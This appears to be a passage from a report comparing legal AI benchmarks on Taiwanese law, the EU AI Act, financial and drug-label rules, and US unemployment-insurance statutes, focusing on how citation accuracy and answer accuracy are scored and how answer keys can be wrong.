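| Gemma | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA | 4.2 | 5.1 | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.9 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen | 33.9 | 42.4 | 33.3 | 45.0 |

Every model did better in the main test, where it cited provisions in passing. In that test, Qwen cited the reference provision in 65.8% of its criminal-law responses and Gemma in 36.8%. The options probably helped by giving clues about the legal issue, and the main test also had no limit on the number of citations.

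Qwen's civil-law results suggest that recall matters. On questions where it had named the provision in the retrieval test, 23.3% of its right answers in the main test missed the provision, compared with 64.1% on the other questions. Liao treats this only as an association, since easier questions could produce the same pattern.

Hit@k suits questions with one governing provision. The road contract from the first section needed four provisions, and Hit@3 would count a list as correct even if the only one it contained was the article defining construction projects. *NitiBench* (2025), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, uses a stricter hit rate that requires the system to find every relevant provision.

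### One sentence about omitting the article number

Liao also ran the civil-law questions with a sentence added to the prompt that allowed the model to reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the exact number. For Gemma, LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini, the share of responses with an article number fell from between 70.7% and 89.7% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points. For Qwen, the share fell from 96.4% to 57.3% and accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.4%.

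The three models evidently did not need to write an article number to choose an option. After the change, 85.7% of their responses without an article number still referred to the law in phrases such as "under the Civil Code", which do not identify a provision that a reader could check.

GPT-4o-mini seemed largely unable to judge how reliable its citations were. When Liao asked it to recite the civil-law provisions, it expressed uncertainty about every one, yet it had included article numbers in 89.7% of its responses to the original prompt. Gemma expressed uncertainty about only 9.3% of the provisions, although its Hit@3 in civil law was the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

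The experiment measured only whether an article number appeared, so it is unclear whether the numbers the models left out were mainly wrong. An American test suggests that letting models hold back doesn't improve the citations they still give. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to recall the cases cited in real court opinions. No model scored above 7 out of 100. Telling the models that they could express uncertainty reduced confident wrong citations but did not make the citations more correct.

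### Luck, partial knowledge and alternative provisions

If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among the four options on the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

GPT-4o-mini's civil-law accuracy of 37.1% implies that it knew the answers to k = 16% of the questions, so about 21 points of its accuracy would be lucky guesses. Those guesses could account for most of the 32.7% of its responses that had the right answer without the provision. Less than 10 points of Gemma's 71.3% accuracy would be lucky guesses, far too few to account for the 63.1% of its responses that had the right answer without the provision.

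Besides guessing blindly, a model may rule out two plainly wrong options, or it may know that an heir's claim lapses after ten years without remembering that the rule is in Article 1146. Liao accepts that multiple choice may make the mismatch larger than open questions would. A missed provision therefore shows that the response failed to give a correct legal basis that a reader could look up, but not that the model reasoned from the wrong rule.

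The matcher accepts only the reference provision, even when the facts support more than one. In a civil service examination paper, *111 年特種考試地方政府公務人員考試試題* (2022), an heir sues over inherited land on the basis of both inheritance and ownership. The other heir replies that the inheritance claim has lapsed, so the choice of basis might decide the case. The scope of Article 1146, which covers inheritance claims, has also been disputed. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 437* (1997) reviewed a Supreme Court precedent that barred claims under the article if the infringement began after the inheritance did.

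Some of the citations that Liao counts as misses may therefore be defensible, and the study does not estimate how many. A lawyer could estimate the number by reading a sample. Question 42 would probably stay a miss, since none of Gemma's 15 citations was to Article 767, which covers an owner's claims.

The matcher is lenient about extra citations, counting a hit however many other provisions the response cites. For all four models in both fields, more hits came with other provisions than without. Like F1, the matcher doesn't distinguish useful supporting articles from irrelevant ones.

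### Stronger models and open questions

Liao chose the four models to represent different kinds of use and left open whether frontier models would do better. The closest evidence comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) turned court decisions into open questions and tested 33 models on 500 of them. Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's rubric, and a program compared the sections each answer cited with those the court had relied on.

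Answering from memory, Gemma 4 31B, one of Liao's models, had a citation F1 of 0.31. The closed models of the large providers ranged from 0.26 to 0.60. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing one. The best models now rarely invent Thai provisions, but they still differ from the court on which provisions matter. They would probably have lower mismatch rates than Liao reported, though not zero.

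With a search tool, every closed model had higher recall (0.69 to 0.88) than precision (0.36 to 0.61) because it tended to cite more sections than the court did. Liao's hit measure would favour models that do this.

In the Thai test, answers with a citation F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points more than answers that cited none of the court's sections. However, citation quality explained only 13% of the differences in score between a model's answers. The judges could also see the citations, so part of the link between citations and scores is built into the scoring. The link is stronger than in Liao's criminal-law results, but still too weak for an answer's score to replace a check of its citations.

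The Thai benchmark also showed that matching article numbers cannot detect when a model applies the wrong version of a law. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 under the text then in force. Legislators later added siblings to the same section, so a model that reads the current text concludes that she can claim and still cites the right section number. On questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, giving models the current text instead of the old one lowered their answer score by 0.45 points but citation F1 by only 0.04.

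Open questions can also make it harder to say whether an answer is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human examiners with language models as graders of Thai bar essays. One essay on a partnership case cited several relevant sections but did not discuss Section 1033, the rule on relations between the partners. Two human graders judged its conclusion wrong, while three language models accepted it as close enough to the reference answer. Liao avoided this kind of dispute by using multiple choice.

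### Liao's reporting format

Liao proposes that benchmarks with verified provisions report answer accuracy, Hit@k and all four joint outcomes. They should also separate responses with no citation from responses that cite only other provisions, and show whether a hit came with extra citations. Qwen's criminal-law results look like this:

| Measure | Result (%) | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 68.8 | |
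| Hit@3 | 45.0 | Hit@1: 33.3 |
| Right answer, provision cited | 44.8 | 6.0 alone, 38.8 with other provisions |
| Right answer, provision missed | 24.0 | 2.2 no citation, 21.8 only other provisions |
| Wrong answer, provision cited | 21.0 | 2.2 alone, 18.8 with other provisions |
| Wrong answer, provision missed | 10.2 | 0.5 no citation, 9.7 only other provisions |

A single combined score would hide most of this. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) averages citation F1, coverage of the reference answer and consistency with it. A complete, consistent answer that cites none of the right sections scores 0.67. So does an answer that cites exactly the right sections and does not contradict the reference answer but covers none of it.

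### TW-LegalBench and replication

No one has yet repeated Liao's joint scoring on another set of questions. The nearest Taiwanese study is TW-LegalBench, from June 2026, which tests answers and citations in separate tasks. Chen and colleagues collected 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official examinations held between 2020 and 2024. They also gave models the facts of 535 criminal cases and asked for the applicable provisions. A program compared the responses with the provisions in the judgment, down to paragraph and item.

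| Model | Multiple choice: correct | Citations: correct | Citations: provision does not exist | Citations: real but not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 24.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9 | 3.9 | 12.3 | 83.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.0 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 89.8 |
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 44.9 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 75.0 |

Llama-Taiwan had the best citation score, though it was the weakest of these four models on multiple choice. Chen and colleagues attribute its citation score to court judgments it had memorised in training. Five of the 13 models reached the bar examination's pass mark on a separate set of essay questions, but none got 10% of its citations right.

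These figures support Liao's view that examination scores are a poor guide to citations, but they come from different questions, and exact matching against a whole judgment is much stricter than Liao's requirement of a single hit. The multiple-choice questions would suit a replication, but their labels name only the relevant statute, not the article, so someone would first have to add and verify the reference provisions.

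Liao has begun testing the same four models on mainland Chinese law, using 30 civil-law questions. Without being asked, three of the models each cited statutes in 89 of 90 responses, and Qwen did so in all 88 available responses. Liao has not yet checked those citations against reference provisions, so the evidence for the mismatch still comes only from Taiwanese law.

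## Questions on the EU AI Act with expected articles

Unlike Liao's examination questions, companies' questions about regulation often involve several provisions and have no answer options. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a benchmark of 110 open questions about the EU AI Act. Each question has a checklist for the answer, and nearly all have a list of articles that the answer should cite. Eight systems answered the questions in a challenge that the German company regenold ran and paid for.

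The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or because Annex III lists its use, such as running critical infrastructure. The Act also distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. The answers to many of the questions depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer.

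### Writing the questions and the answer key

One author wrote the items and another reviewed them. For some items, gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted questions from random pieces of the Act, and the annotator reworked or discarded the drafts. Each finished item contains a question, a model answer, up to five criteria, the expected references and a difficulty estimate.

Virgolin and colleagues use a language model to grade answers (an LLM judge). In early trials, the judge agreed with the annotator more often when it checked separate criteria than when it compared an answer with a reference answer. While writing an item, the annotator could have several language models answer the question, see how gpt-5.4 graded the answers, and revise the criteria. This helped to remove criteria that rejected good answers because of their phrasing. It also fitted the criteria to gpt-5.4, which later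 graded the answers in the challenge.

The simplest items have one criterion and one reference. The question of how the Act defines "risk" requires the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, with Article 3.2 as the reference. (The benchmark writes paragraph 2 of Article 3 as "Article 3.2".)

One of the hardest items is about a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. It wants to know which parts of the Act to read to classify the system and itself, and whether it needs a fundamental rights impact assessment. The answer key lists six references:

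- Article 6.2 and Annex III.2, to decide whether the system is high-risk
- Article 25.1, to decide whether the contractor has become a provider
- Articles 16 and 26, for the duties of providers and deployers
- Article 27.1, on the impact assessment, which is not required for uses under point 2 of Annex III

### Scoring the answer and the references

Each system returns the text of its answer and a separate list of references. The judge marks the text against the criteria, and a program compares the list with the answer key. There are two scores for the text:

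loose answer correctness = 100 × criteria met ÷ all criteria in the benchmark

strict answer correctness = 100 × questions with every criterion met ÷ all questions

Pharos Labs' assistant won the challenge but failed the gas-supply question because its answer left out Article 26 and the duties of deployers. The question has four criteria, so if the answer met the other three, it added three of four possible points to the loose score and none to the strict score.

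For references, the program computes a score for each question and averages the scores:

reference correctness = 100 × expected references cited ÷ expected references

reference conciseness = 100 × expected references ÷ (expected references + extra references cited)

The program computes reference correctness with both loose and strict matching. Loose matching compares only the article or annex, so a citation of Article 27 matches Article 27.1. Strict matching also compares the next level down. If the answer key has Annex VII.5, a citation of Annex VII alone scores 100 on loose matching and 0 on strict matching, but it does not count as an extra reference. Citing a more specific provision than the key does not lower the score.

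The table applies the formulas to three published answers and to an answer with no references. The last column shows the F1 score from the first section for comparison.

| Question | Expected references | References cited | Correctness, strict | Conciseness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas supply (Pharos Labs) | 6 | 3, all expected | 50 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Industrial robot (Pharos Labs) | 2 | 2, one expected | 50 | 66.7 | 0.50 |
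| "Testing data" (GPT-5.5 with retrieval) | 1 | 5, none expected | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Any question, nothing cited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The gas-supply answer cited Article 25.1, Article 27.1 and Annex III.2. Its text also mentioned the obligations in Article 16, but the list of references did not, so the program counted Article 16 as missing.

The "testing data" question asks what the term means and why such data must not leak into training. The expected citation is Article 3.32, one of the Act's definitions. GPT-5.5 cited two paragraphs of Article 9 and three of Article 10. Article 10 sets rules for testing data, but the answer lacked the definition the question asked for.

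An answer that cites nothing gets full marks for conciseness because the formula counts only extra references. It would not get full marks for precision. An answer that cites one wrong article instead of the one expected scores 50 for conciseness.

The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures: the two answer scores, the two reference scores, conciseness of the answer (its word count compared with that of the expected answer), conciseness of the references, professional tone and speed.

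overall score = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈)^(1/8)

Virgolin and colleagues chose the geometric mean because one serious weakness can make a system unusable, and a score of 0 on any measure makes the overall score 0. A system that never cites anything scores 0 overall, but one that often cites nothing can score much higher, because each measure is averaged over the questions before the geometric mean is taken. Suppose a system cites exactly the right references on half of the questions, cites nothing on the rest, and gets full marks on everything else. Its reference scores are 50, 50 and 100, and its overall score is 84.1.

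Twelve questions have no expected references, and the program leaves them out of the reference scores. A system could therefore invent an article when answering one of these questions without lowering its reference scores.

### Five assistants and three baselines

The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to take part. Contestants saw three example questions but none from the benchmark. The organisers tested the contestants' systems between May and mid-August 2026. For comparison, they tested three off-the-shelf systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval program that found five excerpts from the Act for each question, and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

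The table gives results for single questions without a preceding conversation, which Virgolin and colleagues call easy mode. Each overall score is the geometric mean of their eight published measures.

| System | Answers, strict | References, loose | References, strict | Reference conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 83.4 | 91.7 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 57.5 | 86.6 |
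| GPT-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 89.4 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 75.8 |
| Model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.9 | 83.0 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 41.1 | 64.9 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 61.4 |

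Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines, and they did so in both modes. One of the baselines, GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval, did about as well as they did on correctness. Pharos Labs won mainly because its answers were more concise. If the retrieval baseline had matched Pharos Labs' two conciseness scores, its overall score would have risen from 84.2 to 91.5, almost level with Pharos Labs.

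Every system scored lower on strict than on loose reference matching, which is almost inevitable because any reference that passes the strict test also passes the loose one. The gap was 1.5 points for Pharos Labs and 29.4 for the model with built-in search. That model usually found the right article but often not the right paragraph, which is the part someone checking the answer has to read.

Speed had a large effect at the bottom of the table. The speed score starts at 100 and falls by one point for every second a system takes, down to zero. The university lab's system scored 15.9 for speed. If it had been as fast as Pharos Labs' system, its overall score would have been 76.7 and it would have finished fifth instead of last. A compliance officer who would otherwise spend an hour on a question may not mind waiting a minute and a half.

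Answer correctness and reference correctness were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across responses. This is consistent with Liao's finding that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct citation. Liao recommends reporting all four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and correct or incorrect reference. Virgolin and colleagues did not publish these, so it is unclear how many correct answers cited the wrong articles.

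### A longer conversation and a doubtful user

In hard mode, each system first receives a fixed conversation of nine questions and answers about the Act, followed by the benchmark question. After it replies, it receives an automatic message that the answer may contain hallucinations, with a request to think briefly and answer again. Only the final answer counts. The message is the same whether the reply was right or wrong, so a system that changes its answer too readily may abandon a correct one.

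The best systems barely changed, with Pharos Labs losing 0.15 points overall and Ansvar AI 0.35. The model with built-in search gained 5.06 points, and Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the challenge worked as a second attempt when the first answer was weak. Strict reference correctness was less stable in some systems, falling from 66.0 to 51.3 for the university lab's system and from 89.7 to 82.3 for GPT-5.5 with web search. Because hard mode adds both a long conversation and a challenge, the results don't show which caused these drops.

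### Fifty decisions by the judge

The judge marked each answer three times, and its verdicts varied little. After the challenge, a human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. Virgolin and colleagues drew 26 of the decisions from cases where the judge had marked a criterion as failed or had contradicted itself across the three runs, and 24 at random. In two cases, one of the three runs had given the opposite verdict, so agreement would have been 96% if those runs had been drawn instead.

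Fifteen of the 50 decisions were about tone, which passed 99.2% of the time across the whole challenge, so they were a weak test of agreement. There were no disagreements on the other 35, which were about correctness, but with so few cases the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 8%.

The review tested only whether the judge applied the criteria properly. Under its instructions, the judge must never question them, so a human who applied the same flawed criterion would reach the same verdict. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can also meet every criterion and still contain false statements that the judge has no reason to look for. They add that gpt-5.4 may favour answers from models by its maker, OpenAI, and two of the baselines use an OpenAI model. Nobody asked the contestants which models they used.

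### Misses that may be defensible

The industrial robot question shows how an answer can miss an expected reference when two provisions support the same conclusion. A manufacturer has added an AI module to a robot to slow it down near workers. The robot has already passed a safety assessment by an outside body. The manufacturer asks whether the module needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, and whether it must submit the system to the EU database of high-risk systems. The answer key lists Article 43.3 for the assessment and Article 71.1 for the database. Pharos Labs cited Articles 43.3 and 49.1. Eight systems answered the question in two modes each, and 15 of the 16 answers missed at least one expected reference.

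Article 49(1) requires providers to register high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", except those in point 2 (European Commission, *Article 49*). The robot's module is high-risk because of Annex I, so the duty does not cover it. Article 71(1) requires the Commission to set up the database, which includes the Annex III high-risk systems covered by Article 6(2) and "registered in accordance with Articles 49 and 60" (European Commission, *Article 71*).

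Under either article, the manufacturer does not need to register. Article 49 is arguably the better basis, because the question is about a company's duty to register and Article 71 refers to Article 49 for registration. Yet Pharos Labs lost half of its correctness score and a third of its conciseness score on this question for citing Article 49. The Commission's pages show no later amendment to either article, so the problem does not come from a change in the law.

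One question asks what duties and exceptions the Act sets for systems that interact directly with people. The expected articles are 50(1) and 50(4). All 16 answers missed a reference, and Pharos Labs cited only 50(1). Article 50(4) covers a different subject, the labelling of artificially generated or manipulated content, as the amended Article 50(7) confirms in describing the duties in paragraphs 2 and 4. A careful lawyer might mention Article 50(4) for a chatbot that produces such content, but it does not obviously belong in the answer.

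Virgolin and colleagues scored 98 questions for references, so each question is worth about one point. Pharos Labs fell 6.1 points short of full marks on strict reference correctness in easy mode. It lost half a question on each of the two disputed references, Articles 71.1 and 50.4, which together make up about a sixth of the shortfall. Errors in the answer key matter more as systems approach full marks, because they account for a larger share of the remaining misses.

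Some criteria for the text are also open to dispute. The most-failed question is whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The criterion requires a clear no and rules out "not necessarily", which Pharos Labs had written. Of the judge's 48 verdicts, 45 were fails. But according to the sample conversation in hard mode, the exception for narrow tasks does not apply when a system profiles people. A deduplication tool that also profiles applicants would then be high-risk, so "not necessarily" is the more accurate reply. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

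### A key for the law of 1 May 2026

The benchmark tests the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended it since 27 July. Several of the published questions now have a different legal basis:

| Question | Law on 1 May 2026 | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI assessment for the industrial robot | Article 43.3 expected | Machinery is in Section B of Annex I, to which Article 43 does not apply |
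| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Question names Article 10(5) | Legislators deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to Article 4a |
| High-risk systems already on the market | Question uses 2 August 2026 as the cut-off | Article 111(2) refers to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Meaning of "AI regulatory sandbox" | Articles 3.55 and 57.5 expected | Article 57(5) keeps its number but has new wording |

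The robot question is the most awkward because its expected reference, Article 43(3), is out of date. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few articles of the Act apply to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write the other requirements into the separate regulation on machinery. The manufacturer still needs no separate assessment under the AI Act, but the reason is now Article 2(2). An up-to-date assistant that gave the right answer and cited Article 2(2) would lose the mark for the reference, while an outdated one that cited Article 43(3) would lose no marks.

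The change also came during the challenge. Organisers were still testing systems in mid-August, and the instructions for the baselines did not mention a date. A system with web search could therefore have found the new text and lost marks for using it. Virgolin and colleagues did not publish the date of each test, so the paper does not show whether this happened.

In the Thai benchmark, a model could apply the wrong version of a law and still match the section number. In the AI Act benchmark, a current and correct citation can also look wrong when compared with an outdated answer key. Storing the date of the law with each question and giving that date to the model would solve part of the problem. Updating the key is also feasible, as there are only 110 questions and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides a marked-up text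 of the whole Act.

### Financial rules and drug labels

Two larger benchmarks link each regulatory question to passages of text instead of article numbers. One of them, ObliQA, which Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *RIRAG*, has 27,869 questions about the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages containing obligations, and the passages used for each question serve as its reference. Experts from the regulator checked 991 questions and found 86.9% of the linked passages relevant. They were not asked to search the rules for relevant passages missing from the reference.

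ObliQA scores the search for passages separately from the answer. The search score is recall@10, the share of linked passages among the first ten results, so extra passages do not count against a system. A simple keyword search reached 76.1% and the best system 79.5%. For the answer, Gokhan and colleagues devised a score called RePASs, which needs no model answer:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) ÷ 3

A small language model estimates how well the source passages support each sentence of the answer (E) and how far they contradict it (C). O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. The best baseline system scored 0.320 for E, 0.131 for C and 0.222 for O, which gives a combined score of 0.470. An answer unrelated to the passages, scoring 0 on all three, would still get 0.33 overall.

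Answers from the regulator's experts scored 0.810. Their contradiction score was 0.334, more than twice the baseline's, which suggests that the small model often flagged contradictions where there were none. RePASs also rewards adding obligations to an answer, and *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), a paper on an entry in a later competition, includes a prompt that tells a model to insert any that are missing. RePASs comes closer than article matching to testing whether the source establishes the claim, but it does not check whether the answer names the rule, so a user might be unable to look it up. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the two-step design of searching and then answering.

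FDARxBench comes from work with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose staff compare applications for generic drugs with the labels of approved ones. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, describe 17,223 questions that a language model wrote from 700 drug labels. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 questions for relevance, and a language model applied the same instructions to the rest. The model under test receives a whole label and must cite the numbered passages behind its answer. The benchmark reports three scores:

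- an LLM judge compares the answer with a reference answer
- a program computes F1 between the cited and expected passages
- another F1 measures whether the model declines to answer when the label lacks the information, as in 3,935 of the questions

The best citation F1 was 0.53 on questions about one section and 0.46 on questions that needed two. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 26 of 34 answers (76%), while the judge for the AI Act agreed on all 50. The samples are small and the tasks differ, but the lower agreement fits Virgolin and colleagues' impression that a judge does better with explicit criteria than with a reference answer in prose.

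Xiong and colleagues also note that some missed citations may not be errors, because drug labels repeat the same facts in several sections while the answer key contains only the passage from which the model wrote the question. They suggest storing a group of equally acceptable passages for each fact, which would take more expert time. With this change, the AI Act benchmark would accept either Article 49.1 or Article 71.1 for the robot manufacturer's database question.

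## US unemployment insurance laws and errors in the official answer key

In a benchmark on American unemployment insurance, the answer key came from a survey by government lawyers, and correcting it raised one system's accuracy from 83% to 92%. By comparison, two disputed references lowered the winner's score in the AI Act challenge by about one point.

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each state writes its own statute within a federal framework. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes a yearly comparison of these laws, covering eligibility, financing and the types of worker included, according to its *State Law Information*. Lawyers call this kind of comparison a fifty-state survey. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test of AI tools against lawyers in which such surveys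 were one of nine kinds of research question.

### Questions from a government survey

About half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment insurance laws, which runs to 200 pages of tables. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a benchmark of 3,700 questions. Each column heading became a question, and each state's entry in that column became the answer for that state.

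Hariri and Ho also wrote 1,272 extra yes-or-no questions. Some of the tables behind them list only the states that differ from a norm, such as those whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. Hariri and Ho asked about every state and took "yes" as the answer for those in the table and "no" for the rest. If the lawyers had overlooked a state's law, the benchmark would contain a wrong "no".

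The department had not published citations for its entries, so the answer key gives conclusions without their legal basis. A system therefore gets credit on LaborBench for a correct yes or no even if it cited the wrong statute.

### Thirty citations checked by hand

Hariri and Ho tested five general models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In most tests, a search program picked five sections of state law for each question and put them in the prompt. Average accuracy was 53.6% without the search and 65.6% with it. The best combination of search program and model reached 71.6%.

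Models still misread laws when they had the text. Colorado and the federal government both count someone as an employer if they employ at least one person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini treated these thresholds as different, reading Colorado's as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

In one version of the test, the model also had to cite whichever of the five sections was most relevant to its answer. Hariri and Ho looked up the governing provision themselves for 30 randomly chosen outputs. The search had found that provision for 93% of the outputs, but the model cited it in only 73%. When the right provision was among the five, the model cited it only 77% of the time. Even when the model cited the right provision, its yes-or-no answer was correct only 79% of the time.

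The 73% comes from only 30 outputs, so it could be off by about 16 points either way. Still, the result adds to Liao's findings on Taiwanese law, where models had to recall the provision. Here the models often chose another provision even though the right one was in the prompt.

### STARA and two commercial tools

In the follow-up, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types to three systems built for surveys of this kind. One was the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which researchers at Stanford developed. As Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Is the Law?*, it works in four steps:

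1. A program splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then combines or divides them into pieces of about 1,000 words.
2. It adds the context that each piece needs, such as definitions from elsewhere in the code and the opening words of a sentence that continues over several numbered points.
3. A keyword filter removes provisions that are unlikely to matter.
4. A language model reads every remaining provision and decides whether it meets the user's criteria.

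Ordinary retrieval gives the model a handful of passages, while STARA can process thousands, so it took about 3.3 hours to survey all fifty states for one question.

The other two systems were the survey tools in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI and LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI. Both companies advertise fifty-state surveys in minutes. Lexis+ AI accepts questions of up to 5,000 characters, but Westlaw AI accepts only 300, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background from its prompts. For the question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received over 1,500 characters explaining the federal rule and what counted as a difference from it.

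One pair of prompts in the appendix doesn't match at all. STARA and Lexis+ AI had to say whether a state has specific provisions on alcohol and drugs. The prompt for Westlaw AI is about whether the state considers employers other than the last one when someone is dismissed for gross misconduct. This may be a printing error. If it isn't, Afane and colleagues marked some of Westlaw AI's answers against the wrong question.

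Precision and recall here refer to the "yes" answers:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary retrieval (Hariri and Ho) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, corrected key | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

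Afane and colleagues label the retrieval row as the best model from the earlier study, but its figures match the average of all the earlier retrieval setups. The most accurate single setup scored 71.6%, which reduces STARA's lead from 17 points to 11.

### Answering yes to everything

A system that always answers yes finds every law, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.50, so its F1 is 0.67, higher than that of either commercial tool. (The text of the paper gives the F1 as 73%, but this precision and recall produce 0.67.) Afane and colleagues conclude that both tools did worse than a system that does no research.

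For Westlaw AI, this depends on which answer key is used for the baseline. Its precision of 0.50 means that it gave one wrong yes for every right one. Let p be the share of questions whose answer is yes. Right yeses then make up 0.91p of all the answers, wrong yeses another 0.91p, and missed yeses 0.09p. The errors add up to p, so:

accuracy = 1 − p = 0.58, which gives p = 0.42

Calculating p from the other systems' rows gives almost the same value. On a key with 42% yes answers, always answering yes would have an F1 of 0.59. Westlaw AI's F1 was 0.64, so it did slightly better than this baseline on the key used to score it. The published baseline assumes that half of the answers are yes, which is true only of the corrected key. Lexis+ AI scored below the baseline for either key.

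Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Because 42% of the answers in the key are "yes", a system that answered "no" to every question would be right 58% of the time, as often as Westlaw AI, without finding a single law. Lexis+ AI was more accurate than Westlaw AI but missed 71% of the laws in the key. A lawyer who needs a complete survey might prefer Westlaw AI's list, though half of it would be wrong.

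Many of Westlaw AI's wrong answers cited real provisions. Asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited four provisions, on child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits and collection within the food stamp program. None of them allows the deduction. For Tennessee, it described a 120-day deadline for employers' voluntary contributions that does not appear in the section it cited.

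Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states it had to cover at once. On 24 questions, Afane and colleagues compared its full survey with queries about up to three states. With the narrower queries, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The scores in the table come from the full survey, so they may understate how well the tool does on questions about only a few states.

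### Fifteen states instead of ten

Self-employment assistance lets unemployed people keep receiving benefits while they start a business. The department's survey listed ten states with such a scheme or a law authorising one. STARA identified nine of them, plus California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. The researchers read the statutes and concluded that all five additions belonged on the list. Maryland and Vermont had active schemes, Minnesota had an equivalent scheme under another name, and California and Washington had laws but no active scheme.

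The department was familiar with self-employment assistance programs. A 2012 act provided $35 million in grants for them, and states applied to the department for the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program*.

These figures show how omissions in a key affect a good system. STARA named 14 states, of which the key contained nine, so its precision was 9/14, or 0.64. With the five added to the key, its precision is 14/14. Now imagine a system that named the same nine states and nothing else:

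| System | Key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA, 14 states | Original, 10 states | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Imagined system, 9 states | Original, 10 states | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| STARA, 14 states | Corrected, 15 states | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Imagined system, 9 states | Corrected, 15 states | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The system that missed the same laws as the lawyers scores best by a wide margin against the original answer key. An incomplete key lowers the precision of systems that find laws its makers missed, and it raises the recall of systems that miss the same laws.

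This discovery led Afane and colleagues to check all 181 of STARA's "yes" answers that the key marked as wrong. They found that 135 were correct. Another 44 contained reasoning errors, and in the other two STARA had cited a law from the wrong state.

The largest group of omissions concerned the conditions for waivers, which let people keep benefits that a state overpaid. For California, the department listed only financial hardship. Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also covers cases where recovery would be "against equity and good conscience" or where the employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had nine omissions among 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none.

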